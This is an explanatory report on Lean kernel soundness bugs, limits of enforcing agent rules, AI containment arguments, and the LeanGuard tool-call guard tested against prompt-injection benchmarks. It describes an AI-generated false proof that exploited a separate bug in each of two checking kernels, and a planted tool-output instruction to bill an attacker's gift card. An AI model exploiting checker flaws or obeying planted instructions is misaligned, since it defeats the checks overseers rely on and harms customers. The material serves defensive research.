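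The flaw concerned nested inductive types, which are data types defined using other data types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. When the kernel processed such a definition, it dropped some of the arguments before checking them. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains this in a postmortem excerpted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, and stresses that the error was in the program and not in Lean's logic. Ordinary source code could not trigger it, because elaboration checks those arguments before the kernel receives them, so an attacker had to send the definition to the kernel directly. But the faulty definition remained intact when exported to plain data, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) confirms that the attack worked even against Comparator.

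Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, reported the flaw to a security mailing list and compared it to a software supply chain attack, since one hostile dependency could corrupt the results of every project that builds on it. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists it as a medium-severity vulnerability. Brossard quotes de Moura's prediction that "This is going to keep happening," and advises users to recheck their existing proofs with the repaired kernel. This works because a proof that passes the repaired kernel does not depend on the old flaw.

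The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists several more soundness bugs, one of which affected users of Comparator. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI later used the company's internal models to find and report three further ways to prove `False`. Lean's developers fixed them in a patch on 21 August. One involved a 32-bit counter that Lean uses to manage memory. A crafted input could make the counter overflow, as the eight-bit total did in the purchasing agent's guard, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory this could lead to a false proof.

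That bug shows that the trusted base includes the memory management beneath the kernel and the library that handles large numbers, as well as the kernel's own 8,000 lines. According to *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026), Lean's portable Linux releases had used an old version of that library, whose bugs could produce wrong results in rare cases.

None of Selsam's three bugs endangers a developer who only builds their own code. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) notes that all three need a deliberately constructed input. It also describes new defensive checks. One of them checks the rules the kernel generates for each data type, which the kernel previously added unchecked.

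In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2025) had already identified where bugs were likely. He notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. To make Lean 4 faster, the developers added fast arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types and built-in projections (which pick one field out of a record) to the kernel. The Collatz bug was in the code for nested types, Hanson's trick exploited the fast arithmetic, and one of Selsam's bugs involved projections.

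### When a second kernel helps

The usual defence against a flawed kernel is to require a second kernel to accept the proof too. The table shows how nanoda, one such kernel, compared on five flaws in the official kernel.

| Flaw in Lean's official kernel | Fixed | Did nanoda share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked arguments in nested data types (#14576) | 28 July | No, but a version from a week earlier accepted the false proof because of a separate bug |
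| Failure to recognise that a type might be a proposition (#14613) | 10 August | No |
| Equality tests whose result depended on earlier tests (#14806) | 21 August | No |
| Malformed terms classed as "not a proposition" (#14807) | 21 August | Yes |
| Memory corruption after a counter overflow (#14838) | 21 August | No |

Let A be the set of false proofs that the official kernel accepts, and B the set that nanoda accepts. A user who requires both approvals is exposed only to

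A ∩ B,

the false proofs that get past both kernels. If false proofs turned up at random, this would be excellent protection. Two kernels that each wrongly accepted one bad proof in a million, independently of each other, would both accept only one in a trillion. But an attacker chooses which proof to submit, so the odds for a random proof matter little. The protection is complete if A ∩ B is empty, and otherwise it depends on how hard it is to find a member.

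Checking a proof with two kernels can protect the user even if both kernels have flaws. Suppose an attacker knows one trick that works only on the official kernel and another that works only on nanoda. A file that uses both tricks fails, because each kernel rejects the trick meant for the other.

Kumar's proof got around this obstacle by exploiting a different bug in each kernel. The official kernel never checked one part of the definition, so he could put anything there without affecting whether that kernel accepted the proof. Nanoda did check that part, but an older version had an unrelated bug in how it checked projections, and it accepted the expression he put there.

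Jeremy Chen reported the bug in nanoda, and Bailey's project fixed it, a week before Gopinathan reported the one in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works as long as users keep both programs up to date, since the attack needed a separate bug in each.

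That was a fair conclusion in July, but the proposition bug (#14807) weakened it in August. The two kernels had the same flaw, so one false proof passed both, and no update was available until someone discovered the problem. The kernels were evidently not fully independent, even though different people had written them in different programming languages.

Kernels may share mistakes partly because Lean's logic has no complete written definition apart from the code. Lean's manual describes the core theory as simple enough for others to implement, but Thomas complains that in practice the theory is "whatever the kernel accepts". Anyone who writes a new kernel then has to consult the old one for details and may copy its errors. This happened with lean4lean, a kernel that Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean itself. It had the Collatz bug because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official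 code. Lean's developers believe that it did not have the proposition bug, so a user who ran the current versions of all three kernels would have been protected from both.

The manual's assumption about kernels is that no single implementation bug affects all the checkers at once. Kumar's proof, which relied on separate bugs, shows that this is not enough. The user needs at least one checker to reject each false proof. Reservoir's condition, that at least one kernel is correct, guarantees this but is stricter than necessary, because two faulty kernels would also suffice if no false proof passed both.

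### Whether people would notice

A false proof of a famous conjecture attracts attention, so experts may find a trick that the software missed. Max and Thomas have bet $256 on how well this scrutiny works. Max wins if, within a year of their post, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator but has a flaw that takes at least 48 hours to discover, despite the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers. Misleading theorem statements and kernel exploits both count as flaws.

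Thomas expects more kernel bugs and expects AI systems to exploit them, but he is betting against Max because he thinks exploits are fragile. Once a proof is in the plain export format, investigators can load it into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it in many ways without running the attacker's code. For instance, if they convert the faulty definition from the Collatz proof back into ordinary source code, elaboration reports an error. A program could run this test on every definition in a library.

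Max doubts that human reviewers will keep up as models improve. The Collatz case is mixed evidence. Three days passed between publication and diagnosis, but Max concedes that anyone who reviewed the file, including Claude, could tell it was cheating. The size of the file may matter more than how clever the exploit is. Thomas thinks people can audit a small file well, but he worries about an exploit buried in a very large one. Nobody could rely on reading the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, for example.

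Most proofs about software will never get this sort of scrutiny. Experts won't argue online over a proof that a company's payment guard is correct, so the company depends almost entirely on the automated checks.

### Verified kernels and Gödel's limit

Carneiro names three ways to keep errors out of a kernel: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification. He expects little from testing, because soundness bugs tend to occur in cases the developer never thought of. He wrote his reimplementation, lean4lean, in Lean so that he could also prove theorems about it. It runs 20 to 50% slower than the official kernel and can check all of Mathlib. The attempt to verify lean4lean uncovered a soundness bug in the official kernel. In 2025, however, the proof did not yet cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug later appeared. The soundness proofs for two of the checkers used on the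 Riemann proof are complete, but they assume that set theory is consistent.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic and axioms that an algorithm can list cannot prove its own consistency. The proof uses a sentence G that amounts to "this system does not prove G". If the system proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which would refute G, so a consistent system does not prove G. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent system cannot do.

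Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to Lean, so any proof that Lean's logic is consistent has to assume something Lean cannot prove. Carneiro's earlier work proved the consistency of an older version of the logic by assuming the usual axioms of set theory and the existence of inaccessible cardinals, which are very large infinite sets that those axioms cannot prove to exist. The proof does not carry over directly to Lean 4, because nested inductive types and a new rule for records changed the theory.

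Gödel's theorem has few practical consequences here. It gives no reason to think that Lean is inconsistent. Even if Lean could prove its own consistency, the proof would not be reassuring, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that it is consistent. The theorem also does not prevent Lean from proving that a checker follows the rules of Lean's logic exactly. Such a proof guarantees that, if the logic is consistent, the checker never accepts a proof of `False`. It can therefore exclude programming errors like the Collatz bug and the flaws that Selsam reported.

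The program that checks the proof about the checker could also have bugs. *A self-verifying theorem prover* describes one way to limit this regress. The method starts with a checker that accepts only the most primitive steps of logic and is simple enough for people to judge by reading it. Ten more checkers follow, each accepting kinds of steps that the previous ones did not, so proofs become shorter and quicker to check. The eleventh resembles a simplified version of a full automated prover. Trust in it comes from formally verifying the more capable checkers, starting from the one that people have read.

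## Which rules can be enforced by checking actions

A machine-checked proof can show that a guard follows its rule, but some rules are beyond any guard. A guard sees one tool call at a time and has to decide before the call runs, without knowing what the agent will do next. Suppose the company with the purchasing agent, which now also handles customers' refunds, wants four rules:

- Total spending stays within 100.
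- The agent eventually pays every refund it owes.
- The agent's purchases reveal nothing about a secret, such as a plan to open a second office.
- The agent's messages are true.

A guard that can only allow or deny calls can fully enforce the spending limit, but none of the others.

### Safety and liveness

The standard definitions come from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states (if a program stops, its last state repeats forever) and a property as the set of runs that comply with a rule. Write P for the property, σ for a run and σᵢ for the first i states of σ. P is a safety property if

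for every σ ∉ P there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β.

Every violation of a safety property happens at a definite point and cannot be undone later. The spending limit is a safety property. If the agent pays 60 and then 70, the payment of 70 breaks the limit, and no later payment can lower the total because payments are never negative.

P is a liveness property if

for every finite sequence α there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P.

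The refund rule is a liveness property, which means that any finite run can be continued in a way that satisfies it. For example, an agent that has owed a refund for ten years could still pay it tomorrow.

Many rules combine safety and liveness. "Buy nothing until the refund is paid, and pay it eventually" forbids early purchases, which is a safety property, and requires a payment, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Call a point in a run hopeless if no continuation from there complies with P. The first set, the safety property, consists of all runs that never reach a hopeless point. The second set, the liveness property, consists of the runs in P and all runs that reach a hopeless point. A run in both sets never reaches a hopeless point, so it must be in P. The second set is a liveness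 property because every finite beginning has a continuation in it. If a beginning has no continuation in P, it has already reached a hopeless point, so all its continuations are in the second set.

### Guards that can only stop a run

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would break the rule. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. The argument depends on how little the monitor knows:

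- It sees only the actual run, so the rule must judge each run by itself.
- It cannot see the future, and the program might stop at any moment. If the run so far breaks the rule, the monitor cannot let it continue in the hope that later steps will put things right.
- It must reject a bad run after finitely many steps, because a monitor that waits forever never stops anything.

Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property. Schneider adds that letting the program try a different step, as a guard does when it denies a call, does not make more rules enforceable.

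A guard can enforce the spending limit by remembering only s, the amount already spent, and allowing a purchase of amount a only if s + a ≤ 100. The company can easily combine guards for several safety properties by running them all and denying a call if any guard denies it. This works only if the guards monitor the same run. Two purchasing agents with separate guards and separate limits of 100 can spend 200 between them. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) makes the general point that agents proved safe individually can still behave unsafely as a group.

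The guard never has a reason to step in under the refund rule, because at no moment has the agent definitely broken it. With a deadline, as in "The agent pays every refund within 24 hours", the rule becomes a safety property, since it is broken as soon as 24 hours pass without payment. But a guard still cannot enforce it, because the deadline will still pass if the guard stops the agent. Schneider noticed this exception, and *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) built it into the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, a monitor can enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failure by blocking them, but it cannot enforce delivery within three time units of a request, because that rule is broken by the passage of time, which the monitor can only observe.

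The company could count tool calls instead of hours and require the agent to pay each refund within ten calls. If the refund is still unpaid after nine calls, a guard can enforce this by denying any tenth call except the refund. However, an agent that stops after nine calls also complies, even if it never pays the customer. The rule may still be useful when the agent has other work to do, since it has to pay the refund before it can continue past the ninth call.

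### Guards that delay or insert actions

Some monitors, called "edit automata", can suppress a program's actions and insert their own, as well as stop a run. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker count a rule as enforced if every run complies after the monitor's edits and the monitor doesn't change runs that already comply.

A rule might require that an entry in the accounts eventually follow every payment. A guard that can only allow or deny actions must either allow the payment, though the entry may never come, or deny it and possibly block a run that would have complied. An edit automaton can hold the payment back, tell the agent that it went through, and release it only once the agent submits the entry.

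This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite run complies with a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings comply. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties. In the accounts example, a compliant run returns to compliance after each entry, so the automaton can then release the actions it has held back.

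The method works only if the monitor can pretend that an action has happened. Ligatti and colleagues concede that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email if the program then needs the reply. The same problem arises with a held-back payment if the agent needs the shop's order number to write the entry. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) therefore analyses guards that must decide on each of an AI agent's calls before it takes effect and cannot undo it afterwards. If every condition in a rule can be checked without error, these guards enforce exactly the safety properties whose violations they can recognise with their memory and tests, except the rule that no run satisfies. They cannot enforce a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, although an edit automaton can.

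Delaying actions does not help with refunds, because the guard cannot delay the customers' requests. Even if it could, a new request might always arrive before the agent has paid the last one. The agent would then always owe a refund, so the guard would never reach a compliant point at which to release what it had held back. Ligatti and colleagues give the same argument for programs that must eventually close every file they open.

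Inserting actions is more promising. A guard could pay a refund itself after 23 hours if the agent has not done so. It would need account credentials, enough money and a working bank, so the guarantee would depend on the payment system. The refund could also conflict with the spending limit of 100. If refunds count towards the limit and the agent has spent 60, a refund of 50 would bring the total to 110. The company can avoid this for refunds it already owes by setting the money aside. The guard would then allow a purchase of amount a only if s + r + a ≤ 100, where r is the total of those refunds.

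### Secrets and true messages

The guard cannot tell from a single run whether the agent broke the secrecy rule, because the rule compares what the agent did with what it would have done had the secret been different. Suppose the agent has read the plan for a second office and buys 20 desks. The shop can learn something from the order if the agent would have bought none without the plan, but not if it would have bought the desks anyway. The guard sees the same purchase in both cases. Computer scientists call a rule about relations between runs a hyperproperty, and *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) points out that agent guardrails cannot enforce such rules because they monitor one run at a time.

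A guard can enforce a stricter safety property instead. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. Likewise, the company could forbid all purchases once the agent has read the plan. The purchases would then be the same whatever the plan contained, as long as the secret did not affect when the agent read it. But the guard would also block an order for printer paper that had nothing to do with the new office. (The exact definition of leakage, which also has to deal with timing, belongs with sandboxes.)

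The rule about true messages is hard to enforce because the guard receives a string such as "Your order left our warehouse on Tuesday" and has to work out what it means and whether it is true. Schneider's theorem does not rule out enforcing this rule, which is a safety property because an agent cannot unsend a false message. Ray discusses a similar rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, where only a fallible judge, such as another language model, can tell whether a text contains personal data. A stricter judge misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless messages. Ray proves that, in a fixed setting, no combination of rules using the same information can beat the best available trade-off. Error rates measured without the guard may also change once it is in place, since an agent may rephrase a blocked message.

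The company could restrict the agent to a fixed sentence with blanks for an order number and a date. A guard could then check the agent's entries against the warehouse's records. This would guarantee that messages agree with the records, but it would also prevent the agent from telling the customer anything else that might be useful.

### Rice's theorem

The guard described so far checks each action when the agent requests it. Some agents write whole programs, so a company may also want to check each program before it runs to see whether it could ever overspend.

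Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given property, if that property depends on what programs do rather than how their code is written, unless all programs have the property or none do. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives staying within a refund limit as an example of a property that is undecidable for this reason.

The proof starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Suppose a program D always answered this correctly. A programmer could then write a program G that takes any program's code and uses D to check whether that program stops when given its own code. G runs forever if D answers yes and stops if D answers no. When G receives its own code, it does the opposite of what D predicts, so D cannot exist.

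For any program T and input I, we can write a script that runs T on I without access to any tools and then pays 101. The script overspends if and only if T stops on I, so a perfect test for overspending would solve the halting problem. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the general proof, which replaces the payment with any behaviour that has the property being tested, or with one that lacks it if a program that does nothing already has the property.

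Anyone can confirm that a program breaks a prohibition, such as a rule on spending, by running it until the violation happens, but no method can recognize every harmless program (Pérez-Acle, 2026, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*). Pérez-Acle's example is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. Tests of up to a million steps find no violation, but a proof that the program is harmless would also prove Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that no such number exists. For secrecy, no method can confirm every violation either. Outputs from two runs may agree so far and differ later, and if one is shorter, the program may just be slow to produce the rest.

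Limiting memory and running time makes these questions decidable, but not easy. Franco and Gershenson show that, with these limits, deciding whether an agent is safe is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general method. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take about as long on some programs as running them for the full time allowed.

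### The argument against containment

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use the halting problem to argue that nobody could reliably contain an AI system far more intelligent than humans. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A superintelligent machine runs a program R on an input D, which describes the state of the world.
2. R can carry out any computation on any input, and it has at least one operation that harms humans.
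3. Containing the machine means preventing it from acting if R would cause harm on input D, and allowing it to act otherwise.
4. Containment therefore requires a procedure that decides, for every R and D, whether R causes harm on D.
5. For any program T and input I, one possible program runs T on I in isolation and then harms humans. It causes harm exactly if T stops on I.
6. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist, and containment is impossible.

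The mathematics is correct, so whether the argument holds depends on its premises. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, challenges the assumption that the machine must be able to run any program. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but engineers need to verify a particular program, which they can write with verification in mind. They could also build an AI system that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

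Some useful systems can work under such restrictions, since a purchasing agent can do its job with a few fixed tools. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that the restrictions would make the machine useless for the hardest problems, such as epidemics and poverty. Many current agents also write and run their own code. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) notes that Python, JavaScript and other general-purpose languages can express any computation, so Rice's theorem applies to any method meant to judge every program an agent might write in them.

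Alfonseca and colleagues prove containment impossible under a definition that requires the controller to stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. Without the second requirement, containment is possible, because the controller can refuse any program it cannot prove harmless. They conclude that, at best, people will have to accept a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. That is true if refusing a harmless program counts as an error, but it does not mean that a harmful program must sometimes get through.

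### Refusing in case of doubt

Without having to solve the halting problem, a guard on tool calls can enforce the payment limit on the script that runs T and then pays 101. If T never stops, the script never requests a payment. If T stops, the guard receives the request for 101 and denies it. The guard denies only payments that would break the limit, so it blocks nothing harmless.

This works because the guard can recognise the forbidden step before it happens. "Harms humans" is much harder to recognise, since harm may result from a series of calls that each look ordinary. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that most existing systems check individual actions, and that none can reliably ensure at scale that a task made up of safe actions is itself safe. A guard against harm therefore has to enforce a stricter rule that it can check, such as a short list of permitted calls.

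The company can require whole programs to come with a proof that they obey the policy. In proof-carrying code, a method from the 1990s that Schneider also discusses, the computer runs a program only if a checker accepts its proof. The program's author has to find the proof and the checker only has to verify it, which Rice's theorem does not rule out. The computer also rejects harmless programs if they arrive without a valid proof.

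Let P be the set of programs that comply with the rule, A the set that the guard admits, and O the set that the company needs it to admit. The guard has to satisfy

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

Rice's theorem rules out a guard that always reaches a verdict and has A = P. But Pérez-Acle shows that a guard can still do its job if a machine can confirm membership in some set between O and P.

The guard therefore refuses the harmless programs in P that are not in A. It must refuse the Goldbach program until somebody proves the conjecture, even if the program is harmless. A longer list of rules admits more programs but never all the harmless ones. Pérez-Acle proves that any reliable rulebook of n bits leaves out a compliant program of roughly n bits. His simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that such cases are rare unless somebody constructs them deliberately. In practice, a company is more likely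 to lose harmless programs because nobody has found a proof for them, and to lose harmless actions, such as the order for printer paper, because a stricter rule forbids them.

A guard that denies every call, like the access-rule program that never allowed anything, keeps the agent within its budget, so the company also has to specify what the guard must allow. Measurement is needed to find out how often a real guard refuses harmless calls. Refusals can also be dangerous. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers cases in which the excluded options are needed for safety. A guard that denies all payments to unfamiliar suppliers would block payment to the only plumber who can fix a gas leak at night.

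## Guards that check each tool call

The purchasing agent's guard compares s + a with 100, so it needs a reliable value for s. The agent's own figure may be wrong because it lost track of its spending or read on a hostile web page that the shop had cancelled an earlier payment. A guard that relied on that figure could let the payment of 70 through. LeanGuard, the guard that Sankar and colleagues wrote in Lean, takes such facts from the systems that hold the real records. Its proofs show that it applies its rules to those facts correctly.

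### Where the facts come from

When the agent proposes a call, the surrounding software intercepts it before it reaches the tool. The domain adapter then takes a snapshot of the backend, the database or service that holds the accounts and orders, and uses it to work out the facts the policy needs, such as who owns an order or how much an account has spent. LeanGuard also keeps its own history of calls and outcomes. It stores each call with the facts that held when the call went out, so later tool output cannot change the record.

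Sankar and colleagues illustrate this with a shop's agent that is handling an exchange. An attacker plants text in a tool's output, falsely stating that the customer has already approved the exchange and instructing the agent to bill the price difference to the attacker's gift card. An unguarded agent bills the card. LeanGuard denies the call because its records contain no confirmation and the card is not on the customer's account. The agent then asks the customer, who confirms on a trusted screen, and LeanGuard allows the reissued call.

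A confirmation is valid only once and only for one exact proposal, including its arguments and the state of the backend. If a manager approves a payment of 40, the agent cannot use that approval for a payment of 70 or for a second payment of 40.

The guarantee now depends on the adapter and the confirmation screen. If the adapter reads the wrong account, every proof about the guard is still valid, but the verdict may be wrong. Consent is harder to record correctly than an account balance, and LeanGuard's theorems do not cover the step that turns an ordinary conversation into a consent record. In the experiments, a separate language model call replaced the confirmation screen. An audit found some incorrect approvals, including one that left out the customer's payment limit.

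### The admission rule

A LeanGuard policy can contain permits, which mark a call as belonging to an authorised class, requirements, which add conditions that must also hold, and forbids, which block a call outright. For the purchasing agent, a permit could cover payments from the company's account, a requirement could set the limit of 100, and a forbid could block payments to suppliers on a sanctions list.

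Let p₁, …, pₖ be the permits that apply to a call, r₁, …, rₘ the requirements and f₁, …, fₙ the forbids. Write E for the condition that LeanGuard evaluated all of them without an error. It allows the call exactly when

(p₁ ∨ … ∨ pₖ) ∧ (r₁ ∧ … ∧ rₘ) ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ … ∨ fₙ) ∧ E,

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". At least one permit has to hold, so LeanGuard denies any call that the policy does not mention. A single unmet requirement also leads to a denial, however broad the permit is.

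Condition E deals with missing data. If the sanctions list fails to load, a poorly designed guard might find no entry for the supplier and allow the payment. LeanGuard distinguishes a false condition from one it could not evaluate, and it "fails closed", meaning that it denies the call whenever an evaluation fails.

Some rules depend on what has already happened, and LeanGuard has three operators for them. PREVIOUS means that something held at the preceding relevant event. ONCE means that a matching event occurred earlier, and SINCE means that a condition has held continuously since some event. "The agent may pay an invoice only after reading it" uses ONCE. "The manager has not withdrawn the approval since giving it" uses SINCE. The policy can also set a time window, such as the last ten minutes, and a scope, such as events about the same invoice. Without the scope, an agent that had read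 one invoice could pay all of them. Because the operators refer only to the past, LeanGuard can evaluate them when the call arrives, so its rules stay within the safety properties that a guard can enforce.

### What the soundness theorem covers

Code that evaluates such rules can easily contain mistakes, for example at the edge of a time window. To rule them out, Sankar and colleagues defined what a policy means separately from the code, using LeanLTL, a Lean library for temporal logic, and proved that the code agrees with the definition. LeanLTL's operators look forward along a sequence, so the history has to run backwards. If event e₁ happened before event e₂, the sequence of states is

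[e₂, e₁], [e₁], [ ].

Each step in this sequence goes one event further back, so ONCE becomes the standard operator "finally", SINCE becomes "until", and PREVIOUS becomes "next". Sankar and colleagues proved that, for histories of any length, the evaluator returns true exactly when the formula holds on this sequence. They also extended the result to the whole admission rule. By the soundness theorem, every call LeanGuard allows satisfies the admission rule as LeanLTL interprets it.

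Lean checks these proofs only when the developers build the policy, and a script then rejects any theorem that depends on `sorry` or a nonstandard axiom. For each call, LeanGuard runs a compiled version of the Lean definitions. The theorem is about the definitions themselves, so Lean's compiler is part of the trusted base.

The soundness theorem holds for every policy, including one that permits everything, so it cannot show that a particular policy is good. A theorem about one policy can be more informative. Sankar and colleagues proved, for a policy from their security tests, that every admitted call names a tool with a reviewed description of its effects, holds a valid grant for each effect, and carries an unused confirmation if it needs approval. The company with the purchasing agent would want a theorem that total spending never exceeds 100. Proving that also requires an argument about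 how each admitted payment changes s.

### Two payments at once

With 60 already spent, the guard denies the payment of 70 but would admit one of 40. Suppose the agent sends two requests for 40 at almost the same moment. If the guard checks both before the bank has recorded either, it uses s = 60 each time and admits both. Total spending then reaches 140, even though each verdict was correct for s = 60.

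LeanGuard prevents this by recording a reservation before it passes an admitted call to the tool. Later decisions take the reservation into account. With q for the total amount reserved, the budget rule becomes

s + q + a ≤ L.

After the guard admits one payment of 40, q is 40. The other request would bring the sum to 60 + 40 + 40 = 140, so the guard denies it. The check and the reservation must happen as one uninterrupted step, or both requests could pass the check before the guard reserves anything.

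If the connection drops and nobody knows whether the bank made the payment, LeanGuard keeps the reservation and does not retry the call automatically. This avoids paying twice, but it may tie up 40 units for a payment that never happened. The stricter policy in the security tests allows no new call while the outcome of an earlier one is unknown.

### Tests with customer service agents

In the benchmark τ²-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer and must follow a written company policy. Sankar and colleagues created 45 Lean rules from the parts of the retail, airline and telecom policies that a guard can enforce. An AI tool drafted the rules and people corrected them. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, then attempted 278 tasks under three conditions: without a guard, with a guard that only refused calls, and with a guard that also explained its refusals.

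Without the guard, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 episodes. This total is a minimum because nobody could reconstruct afterwards whether customers had consented. Seventeen of the calls broke a rule about earlier events, such as a requirement to look up a flight before cancelling it. With the guard, the agents executed no forbidden calls. That result follows from the design, since LeanGuard passes on only the calls it admits and the count uses LeanGuard's own rules, but it confirms that the interception worked.

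A language model judged the episodes against the full written policy. It found violations in 9.7% of the episodes run without the guard and 6.5% of those run with the guard and explanations. The judge was one of the tested models, and the audit found that it sometimes overlooked facts available to the guard. Other flags were about rules that the Lean policy left out, such as when to transfer a customer to a human.

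The agents completed 72.7% of the tasks without the guard, 68.9% when it refused calls without explanation and 70.9% when it explained its refusals. The difference between 72.7% and 70.9% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). But success fell by 7.9 percentage points in retail, while it rose by about 2.5 points in the other two areas. When Sankar and colleagues ran one model four times on a smaller set of tasks, its retail success fell from 86.9% without the guard to 75.0% with it. Part of the loss may come from a rule that limits how often an agent can modify an order. The rule is stricter than the benchmark's policy, and it stopped 158 calls.

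### Tests under attack

DTap is a benchmark of attacks on agents. A direct attack puts the malicious instruction in the request to the agent, while an indirect attack hides it in material that the agent reads. LeanGuard with explanations reduced the success rate of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. The table shows the rates for direct attacks and harmless tasks, with the rate without the guard first.

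| DTap domain | Direct attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All seven tested | 57.9% → 5.9% | 53.1% → 12.5% |
| Telecom | 55.1% → 2.4% | 75.1% → 75.3% |
| Customer service | 72.4% → 7.2% | 71.1% → 29.0% |
| Medical | 53.8% → 14.2% | 45.9% → 0.3% |
| Finance | 35.6% → 0.0% | 86.7% → 0.0% |

The policy was read-only, which explains why the guard protected so well and why it made agents fail so many harmless tasks. Agents could look up public data and the customer's own records but could not change anything. In finance, this meant that neither an attacker nor a customer could get the agent to place a trade. In medicine, the guard refused to register patients, and this refusal was the first obstacle in 992 of the 1,918 harmless cases that agents solved only without the guard.

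Telecom is the fairest test because its harmless tasks rarely require the agent to change a record. In that domain, the guard stopped almost all direct attacks without visibly hindering harmless tasks. The results for the other domains do not show how well LeanGuard would protect an agent that was allowed to do its job. All these rates exclude episodes that the benchmark could not score, which were about 10% of episodes without the guard and 14% with it.

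LeanGuard also has to determine what a call will do before it can allow it. On DTap, it stopped 5,792 calls because it could not do this. Nearly half were general shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer, and 835 were stock orders without a price. The purchasing agent would have the same problem if a shop accepted orders "at the current price", because the guard would have to allow or block the order before a had a value.

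With the guard in place, 289 attacks still succeeded. LeanGuard admitted no call that changed anything in any of these attacks, and in 158 of them it admitted no call at all. The harm was in the agent's reply to the user, which might contain a false diagnosis, misstate the company's policy or ask for card details under a pretext. For customer service and travel attacks that the benchmark judged only by the reply, the guard reduced the success rate from 41.0% to 30.2%. In the medical domain, the success rate of direct attacks that tried to make the agent order excessive tests fell from 41.4% to zero, because they needed a tool call, while the rate for manipulated diagnoses fell only from 53.0% to 25.5%.

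### After a refusal

An agent that learns only that its call failed will often send the same call again. LeanGuard can return the rules that the call broke and a hint such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange", though Lean does not verify the hint. On τ²-bench, these explanations reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised the number of actions that agents later carried out properly, after meeting the missing requirement, from 34 to 48. Most denied actions never went ahead, which was often right because many broke a firm prohibition or repeated something the agent had already done.

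Lean can also search for a permitted version of the call. The search tries up to 32 edits in order of preference and returns the first one it can prove the policy permits. For example, it could change the payment of 70 to 40 if the task allows a smaller purchase. The policy denied 1,613 calls on τ²-bench, 252 of them because of their argument values. The search found a proved repair for 88 of these 252, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. In 64 of the 88, the repair sent a refund to the original payment method.

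The proof shows that the policy allows the edited call, but not that the customer wants it. That depends on a separate, human-written condition specifying which edits preserve the user's intention. A payment of 40 is no use if the only suitable printer costs 70. Sankar and colleagues ran the search after the episodes had ended, so no agent received a repair. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the repaired call on its own. It completed the task in 16 of those 22 cases, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests that the repairs were sensible, although agents that found the right call may have been doing better anyway.

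### A proof for every call

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a more demanding design for financial firms, the Lean-Agent Protocol. A compliance officer writes a rule in English, such as a ban on trades above 10% of the day's available capital, and an AI system called Aristotle translates it into Lean. For every trade the agent proposes, the software generates a claim that the trade satisfies the rules, and the trade goes ahead only if Lean's kernel accepts a proof of that claim.

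For a rule such as s + a ≤ 100, a proof for each call adds little to LeanGuard's approach. Once Lean has checked that an evaluator is correct, running it on 60 and 70 is enough to decide whether the call follows the rule. A proof would leave a record that others could check, and the guard would not have to rely on its own evaluator. Both designs still need the right rule and the right value of s.

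Rashie claims that a check takes about 5 microseconds but reports no experiments with the protocol itself. The figure comes from Amazon's tests of its policy language Cedar, in which a Lean program evaluated access requests without checking a new proof for each one. Checking a proof for each repaired call took Sankar and colleagues a median of 8 milliseconds, more than a thousand times as long but still fast enough for a purchasing agent.

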